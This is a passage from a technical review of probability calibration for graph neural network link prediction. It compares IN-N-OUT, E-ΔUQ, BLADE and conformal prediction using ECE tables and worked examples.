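| B | 1.2 | (1.0, 0.3) | (0.4, 1.1) | 1.00 | 2.58 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| C | −1.2 | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.14 | 1.11 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| D | −1.2 | (0.3, 0.0) | (0.9, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

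If two node pairs, A and B, have the same logit, temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression all give them the same probability. IN-N-OUT can give them different probabilities if the edge changes B's embedding much more than A's.

The two networks learn from data how the temperature depends on the change, so they could also learn the opposite of this pattern. The change is also an imperfect measure of conflict because it depends on how many neighbours the nodes have. If a GNN averages each node's vector with those of its neighbours, one new neighbour has a weight of 1/4 at a node that had two neighbours, but only about 1% at a node that had 100.

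### The three-part loss

IN-N-OUT fits the two small networks by minimising

loss = L_NLL + L_Cal + λ × L_ECE

L_NLL is the cross-entropy on a calibration set of links and sampled non-links. L_Cal is the average of −p over links and +p over non-links, where p is the corrected link probability. L_ECE is the binary ECE with 15 equal-width bins. λ is the value that gives the lowest ECE on a validation set.

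The L_Cal term rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises it in wrong ones, but it also encourages overconfidence. If 70% of a set of pairs are links and both L_NLL and L_Cal are averaged over the pairs, their sum is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.77. But in the published formulas, L_NLL is a sum over all pairs and L_Cal is an average, so with thousands of pairs L_Cal would have almost no effect. The ECE term can counteract any remaining overconfidence.

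Training on ECE also gives IN-N-OUT an advantage in the comparison with other methods, because Nascimento and colleagues evaluate all of them by ECE. They do not report cross-entropy or the Brier score after calibration.

### Results and what the simple methods had to work with

IN-N-OUT had the lowest ECE in 29 of the 35 combinations of five networks and seven graphs. It was also best in all ten additional settings, six with SEAL and four on the larger graphs ogbl-ddi and ogbl-collab. The table shows the ECE for each graph, in per cent, averaged over the five networks.

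| Graph | No correction | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Histogram binning | IN-N-OUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 18.7 | 16.8 | 16.2 | 16.1 | 6.5 |
| CiteSeer | 17.9 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 16.4 | 5.7 |
| PubMed | 19.2 | 15.8 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Twitch | 15.0 | 13.3 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Chameleon | 13.1 | 8.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Bitcoin-Alpha | 20.1 | 13.0 | 10.7 | 10.5 | 6.4 |
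| Bitcoin-OTC | 19.3 | 10.7 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

On Twitch, Chameleon and Bitcoin-OTC, histogram binning's ECE was within half a percentage point of IN-N-OUT's. IN-N-OUT's advantage comes mostly from Cora and CiteSeer, where the simple methods barely reduced the error. For PEG on Cora, the ECE was 27.9% before correction, 27.7% after isotonic regression and 27.4% after histogram binning.

The remaining error is suspiciously large. Cora's training set has about 4,200 links, and a histogram fitted to thousands of representative pairs should leave an ECE of a few per cent at most. A likely cause is that Nascimento and colleagues fitted all the calibrators on the GNN's training partition, as their appendix explains. A GNN has already learned its training links and probably scores them higher than new ones, so a curve fitted to them is wrong for the test set. Nascimento and colleagues suggest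 instead that the simple methods fail because their only information about the graph comes from the logits, but that would limit how well a method separates links from non-links and would not leave a high ECE.

IN-N-OUT used the same training links but was also tuned on the validation set. The experiments therefore show that IN-N-OUT tolerates poor calibration data better than binning does. They don't show whether it would still outperform the other methods if all of them were fitted to held-out pairs.

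IN-N-OUT lost in six settings, three to BBQ and three to histogram binning. Three of the six used GCNs, on PubMed, Twitch and Chameleon. Of IN-N-OUT's 29 wins, 23 were statistically significant, but Nascimento and colleagues separately trained only five networks per setting and calibrated each one five times, so the 25 runs are not independent.

### The ablation and the ranking of links

To test whether comparing the graph with and without the edge matters, Nascimento and colleagues built a simpler version that computes the temperature from the original pair vector h alone. IN-N-OUT had the lower ECE in 12 of 15 settings. Averaged over these settings, the ECE was 15.4% without correction, 5.7% with the simpler version and 4.6% with IN-N-OUT. The simpler version, which needs no second run of the GNN, therefore achieved about nine tenths of the improvement. The ablation does not measure the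 effect of using separate networks for links and non-links, or of the terms of the loss.

IN-N-OUT barely affects the ranking of links. In the appendix, Hits@20 changed by between −1.0 and +3.8 points and improved in most settings. But the uncalibrated Hits@20 figures sometimes differ between the main text and the appendix. For GraphSAGE on Cora, the figure is 25.1% in the main text and 61.5% in the appendix.

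### Limits of IN-N-OUT

IN-N-OUT cannot fully correct a shift because it too only divides logits by positive temperatures. With an intercept of −1.10, a pair scored at 0.6 is a link 33% of the time, but IN-N-OUT cannot lower its probability below 0.5. The gap was larger for VGAE on PubMed, where fewer than 5% of the pairs scored at about 0.6 were links.

Even so, IN-N-OUT's ECE for VGAE on PubMed was only 1.9%. Either such pairs were rare in the test set, or the method gave them the same probabilities as pairs that are links much more often, so that the errors cancelled within each bin. Isotonic regression had a higher ECE, 3.0%, but it can give these pairs a probability of 5%, so it would be more useful to someone deciding which of them to check. One could also apply Platt scaling before IN-N-OUT, though Nascimento and colleagues did not try this.

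The method also takes more computation. A GNN normally computes all node vectors in one run and then needs only the decoder to score each pair. IN-N-OUT has to add each candidate edge and recompute the vectors of its two nodes. Nascimento and colleagues note that this does not change how the computation per prediction grows with the size of the graph. But calibrating every pair in Cora would take about 3.7 million of these local recomputations, so it is more practical to calibrate a shortlist.

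The calibration non-links are a uniform random sample, so IN-N-OUT's probabilities apply to the calibration set's mix of links and non-links. For a set of pairs with a different base rate, they need the base-rate correction, which, unlike IN-N-OUT, can move a pair's probability across 0.5.

### Averaging over random anchors

Trivedi and colleagues' method, E-ΔUQ, instead changes how the network is trained. They argue that errors in link probabilities often start in the node vectors. A link predictor trains only on labelled pairs, so training does not directly check whether a single node's vector is reliable, and the decoder then combines two such vectors.

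E-ΔUQ estimates this uncertainty with anchors, vectors drawn at random from a fixed set. Instead of an input x, a layer receives the pair [x − c, c], where c is the anchor. The pair contains the same information as x, but the anchor changes at each training step, so the network has to learn to predict well with many different anchors. At prediction time, Trivedi and colleagues run the network with ten anchors and average the resulting probabilities. Disagreement among these probabilities indicates uncertainty. The method imitates an ensemble of separately trained networks but requires training only one.

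The comparison covers three versions. Version 1 uses anchors only in the decoder, so the node vectors stay fixed. Version 2 uses anchors inside the encoder, so the node vectors vary with the anchor. Version 3 adds pretraining, in which the encoder learns to reconstruct hidden parts of the node features. The table gives the ECE in per cent over ten random seeds.

| Graph | Ordinary GraphSAGE | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
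|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 35.0 | 26.4 | 17.3 | 15.5 |
| CiteSeer | 30.0 | 30.6 | 28.3 | 25.9 |
| PubMed | 19.8 | 18.0 | 15.4 | 18.2 |

Version 2 had a lower ECE than version 1 on all three graphs, which supports the claim that uncertainty about nodes matters. The evidence is indirect because Trivedi and colleagues did not measure the quality of the node uncertainties. On Cora and PubMed, the best version for each graph had lower average precision than the ordinary network, by 0.5 and 2 points respectively.

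An ECE between 15% and 26% is still high, and the limits of averaging may explain part of this. If three anchors give logits of 0.5, 2 and 3.5, the average probability is 0.82, while the average logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. Averaging therefore pulls probabilities towards 0.5, which helps with overconfidence in both kinds of prediction but cannot remove a shift that all the anchors share. Trivedi and colleagues did not compare E-ΔUQ with Platt scaling or isotonic regression, either of which could be applied to its averaged probabilities.

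### True links that the graph does not record

Calibration methods usually treat a real link that nobody has recorded as a non-link. Shihab, Tamanna and colleagues (2026), in *BLADE*, model truth and recording separately for knowledge graphs. One part of their model estimates the probability p that a fact is true, and another estimates the probability ρ that the graph records it if it is true. For a fact that the graph does not contain, the probability of truth is

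p(1 − ρ)/(1 − pρ)

With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.7, this is 0.18/0.58 = 0.31. But one incomplete graph reveals only the product of p and ρ. If 42% of similar candidate facts are in the graph, p could be 0.6 and ρ 0.7, or p could be 0.7 and ρ 0.6. Shihab and colleagues therefore treat their estimate of ρ as a rough guide.

BLADE also addresses the problem that distance-based models have with probabilities above 0.5. Its logit is α_r(γ_r − distance), where α_r and γ_r are learned, giving each relation r its own slope and intercept. The model also learns from a large language model's plausibility ratings of 20,000 to 60,000 candidate facts. A small network learns to imitate these ratings, so prediction does not require the language model.

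On FB15k-237, BLADE had an ECE of 1.8%, measured with adaptive bins. RotatE, a distance-based model, had 8.2% after temperature scaling, and an ensemble of five RotatE models had 4.5%. Without the language model's ratings, BLADE's ECE was 4.9%, so its advantage over the ensemble depends on them. Shihab and colleagues caution that the language model may have learned some of the benchmark's facts during training. They also claim calibration only for the sets of candidate facts they tested, because a model calibrated on random false facts may be miscalibrated on plausible ones.

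### Conformal link prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees an error rate instead of correcting the probabilities. The user chooses a rate α, say 10%, and the method gives each pair a range that contains the true label at least 90% of the time. Zhao, Kang and Cheng (2024), in *Conformalized Link Prediction on Graph Neural Networks*, apply it to GNNs, with 1 as the label of a link and 0 as the label of a non-link:

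1. Split the links, and an equal number of sampled non-links, into training, validation, calibration and test sets.
2. Train the GNN, and fit two functions that give a lower and an upper bound for each pair's label.
3. For each calibration pair, compute how far the true label y lies outside its bounds: V = max(lower − y, y − upper). A negative value means that y lies inside.
4. Sort the n values of V and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 calibration pairs and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest. Call it q.
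5. For a new pair, lower the lower bound by q and raise the upper bound by q.

If the new pair is like the calibration pairs, its V is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when ordered with the other 99. The guarantee follows because V is then at most q with probability 90/100, and whenever it is, the widened range contains the label.

If a pair's bounds are 0.3 and 0.8 and q is 0.25, widening the bounds by q on each side gives a range of 0.05 to 1.05. This range contains 1 but not 0, so the method predicts a link. If q is 0.35, the range contains both labels and doesn't show whether the pair is linked. The range is for the label, so a range of 0.05 to 1.05 does not mean that the probability of a link is between 5% and 100%.

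Valid ranges can be too wide to use, so Zhao and colleagues also try to narrow them. They found that ranges were narrower on graphs whose degrees follow a power law, with many poorly connected nodes and a few very well-connected ones. Their method therefore removes selected edges to bring the graph closer to that pattern before computing the ranges.

The coverage guarantee depends on the base rate, as calibrated probabilities do. It averages over links and non-links, so with equal numbers of each, 90% coverage could mean 100% for links and 80% for non-links. At Cora's ratio of 693 non-links per link, the same method would cover only about 80% of pairs. The guarantee also requires the calibration and test pairs to be interchangeable. A random split of the links satisfies this, but links that form later may differ from the ones already in the graph.

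*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports that six methods for scoring regulatory links between genes had ECEs between 27% and 47% before calibration. Isotonic regression reduced them to between 6% and 8%. Calibrators fitted on K562 cells, a laboratory cell line, had ECEs between 32% and 42% on T cells, compared with 0.2% to 3.1% for calibrators fitted on T cells. Conformal sets built from one of the six methods, mutual information, reached the 95% coverage target, but only 13.4% of them contained a single label.
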